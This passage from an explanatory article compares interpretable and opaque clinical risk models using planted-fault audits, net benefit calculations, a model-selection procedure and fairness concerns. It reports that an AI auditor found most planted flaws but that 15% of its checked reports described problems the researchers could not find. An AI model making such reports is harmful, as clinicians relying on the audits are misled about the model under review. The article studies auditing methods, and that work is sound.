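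- The model gives too low a risk to a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom.
- A known risk factor has its effect reversed, so that it appears protective.
- The risk jumps suddenly at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

These were large faults. The first kind, for example, would lower a predicted risk of 30% to about 14%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. It could send invented patients to a model and receive predictions, but could not see how the model worked or whether anyone had tampered with it. It audited each model three times, typically in about 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of faulty models (96%). The three audits of a model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

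If a hospital could find 96% of hidden faults in an opaque model, the fault in the invented example would add at most eight expected misses. The interpretable model misses 20 extra cases, so the opaque model would always be better. If the hospital could find only 80% of hidden faults, the lower end of the interval, the interpretable model could be better only if reviewers found nearly every fault in it and p was above about 50%.

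The rate is likely to be lower in practice. The auditor's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and the only flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. Real faults may be smaller or of a kind that nobody thought to list. The study also doesn't measure how much reading a model helps, because the auditor had to treat all four kinds of model as opaque. The missed flaw was in a logistic regression, and a person who could see the full formula might have noticed that a symptom of brain damage lowered the predicted risk of death.

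A detection rate means little without a count of false reports, because a reviewer could detect every faulty model by calling all models faulty. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the original models. Across all audits, 60% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checked reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always first on the list, which would help a busy safety officer. Liu and Yang also wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew what the flaws would be when they wrote it.

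A hospital comparing its own two models should plant the same faults in both and give reviewers equal time to find them. The faults should resemble ones that have occurred in real systems, such as an input that reveals what the physician already suspects. Engineers also have to confirm that each fault affects the model's predictions, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tags. Some reviewers should work without the explanations so that the hospital can measure how much the explanations help.

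Twenty faults per model would be enough to detect a large difference. If reviewers found 16 of 20 in the interpretable model and 6 of 20 in the opaque one, the 95% intervals would be 58% to 92% and 15% to 52%. Distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 70% would take hundreds of faults per model.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses hidden behaviours to evaluate tools for examining language models, notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers implanted the behaviour. It is also unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours helps as much with natural ones. A hospital should therefore treat its measured rates as rough and check whether lower rates would change its decision.

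### When the models raise different numbers of false alarms

So far both models have raised the same number of false alarms. If they don't, the hospital needs an exchange rate between false alarms and missed cases. It already has one in its decision threshold. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, which goes back to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980:

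threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Harm is what a patient without the condition loses from unnecessary treatment, and benefit is what a patient with the condition gains from treatment.

Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine true and false alarms in one number. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to net profit, with true positives as income and false positives as spending in a foreign currency. For N patients and a threshold t,

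net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients have the condition and the interpretable model now raises 480 fewer false alarms. With a 6% threshold, each false alarm offsets 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064, of a true positive.

| Per 10,000 patients | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 300 | 280 |
| False alarms | 1,680 | 1,200 |
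| Cost of false alarms, in cases | 107 | 77 |
| Net benefit, in cases | 193 | 203 |

The interpretable model is now better even if there is no hidden fault. It catches 20 fewer cases, but it also avoids 480 false alarms, which is worth catching about 31 cases. The opaque model would be better only if the hospital accepted more than 24 false alarms for each extra case caught, which corresponds to a threshold below 4%. To include hidden faults, the hospital can replace the extra misses in the break-even formula with the difference in net benefit.

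Both models should also have a higher net benefit than alerting staff about every patient or about none. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* makes this comparison for models that screen for opioid misuse. Here, alerting staff about no one has a net benefit of zero, and alerting them about everyone has a negative net benefit because it causes 9,600 false alarms.

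Using a model can itself be a burden. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients the hospital would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If nurses have to add up a points score by hand, and the hospital would accept this for at most 500 patients per case found, the amount subtracted is 1/500 per patient, or 20 cases per 10,000. That would reduce the interpretable model's net benefit from 203 to 183, below the opaque model's. Having a computer add up the points would avoid most of this burden.

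Differences in accuracy can also understate differences in cost. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studied a system for donor-kidney decisions that settled 93.5% of cases using readable rules. The system was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate than boosted trees, but the average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher. Most of the accuracy gap came from false positives.

Engineers can also train a readable model to maximise net benefit directly. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, do this for points-based risk scores over a range of thresholds chosen in advance. They report that, on eight public datasets, the scores did as well as or better than other readable methods, such as logistic regression and decision trees. This comparison doesn't show whether the scores perform as well as opaque models.

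### A procedure for choosing

Suppose the hospital starts with four invented models, which it has tested on the same 10,000 patients.

| Model | Missed cases | False alarms | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 1,680 | No |
| Neural network | 110 | 1,800 | No |
| Additive model | 120 | 1,680 | Yes |
| Short points score | 170 | 1,680 | Yes |

It could then choose in six steps.

1. **Discard any model that is worse than another on every count.** The neural network misses more cases than the boosted trees, raises more false alarms and is no easier to read.
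2. **Apply minimum safety limits.** If the hospital allows at most 150 missed cases, the points score fails, however easy it is to read. There should also be limits for groups of patients, such as young adults.
3. **Plant known faults in the remaining models** and measure how many the reviewers find.
4. **Calculate the expected harm from each model**, using net benefit if false alarms differ.
5. **Vary each input between its low and high estimates.** If the same model wins throughout, the hospital can choose it. If not, it should first get better evidence on whichever input changes the answer.
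6. **Record the choice and the reasons for it**, including the estimate of p and what would change the decision, and review it when monitoring data arrive.

The first step is sometimes enough. In Liu and Yang's stroke data, the readable models had AUROCs of 0.794 and the opaque ones 0.789 to 0.792, so choosing a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this measure.

The hospital should set its limits before it sees the results, because the limits can change which model looks best. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two FDA-cleared products that look for cancer on mammograms. The first had the higher AUROC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when none of the cases a product ruled out could be cancers, the first could rule out only 167 of about 1,000 cases, and the second 290. The product with the lower AUROC was therefore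 better for a clinic that wanted to spare radiologists the clearly healthy cases.

That requirement is less strict than it sounds, because finding no cancers among 290 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a cutoff chosen to exclude every cancer in one set of patients may not do so in the next. The hospital should therefore check that its limits hold for new patients.

Monitoring can show fairly quickly whether the hospital's estimate was wrong. If the hospital chooses the boosted trees, it should expect about 10 missed cases in the first 1,000 patients, or about 30 if the hidden fault is present. A count of 25 would be a strong reason to stop and investigate. Monitoring works only if someone records missed cases. Joyce and Silcox call for better ways to track both safety events and near misses, such as a low score that a nurse rightly ignored, in *AI Safety in Health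 Systems*.

### What the numbers leave out

The expected number of missed cases counts every miss equally, regardless of which patients are harmed. The 20 extra cases that the interpretable model misses might be spread across all patients, while the 200 caused by a hidden fault might all be among young adults or members of one ethnic group. A hospital that cares about this difference can set a limit on missed cases for each group, but these limits are hard to check for small groups.

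Allen and colleagues want harms and benefits to be fairly distributed, and suggest that a hospital could use a system only for patients who would clearly benefit. If the sepsis model works poorly in young adults, for instance, the hospital could rely on ordinary nursing checks for them. This would protect them from false reassurance, but they would miss any improvement the model might have brought.

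Severity is another value judgement. A missed case is less severe if the patient would have recovered anyway than if the patient dies, and patients may rate disability differently from the committee that chooses the model. Allen and colleagues propose focus groups, which could help with this judgement. They also say that patients should be able to refuse an AI system that deals with them directly, and a low error rate does not remove that choice.

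Some patients may also have a claim to know the reasons for a decision, even if knowing them prevents no errors. Rationing dialysis, an example from Babic and colleagues, is the clearest case. A hospital that accepts such a claim should make a readable rule a minimum requirement rather than add a few points for interpretability to a model's score, because a sufficiently accurate opaque model could make up for those points.
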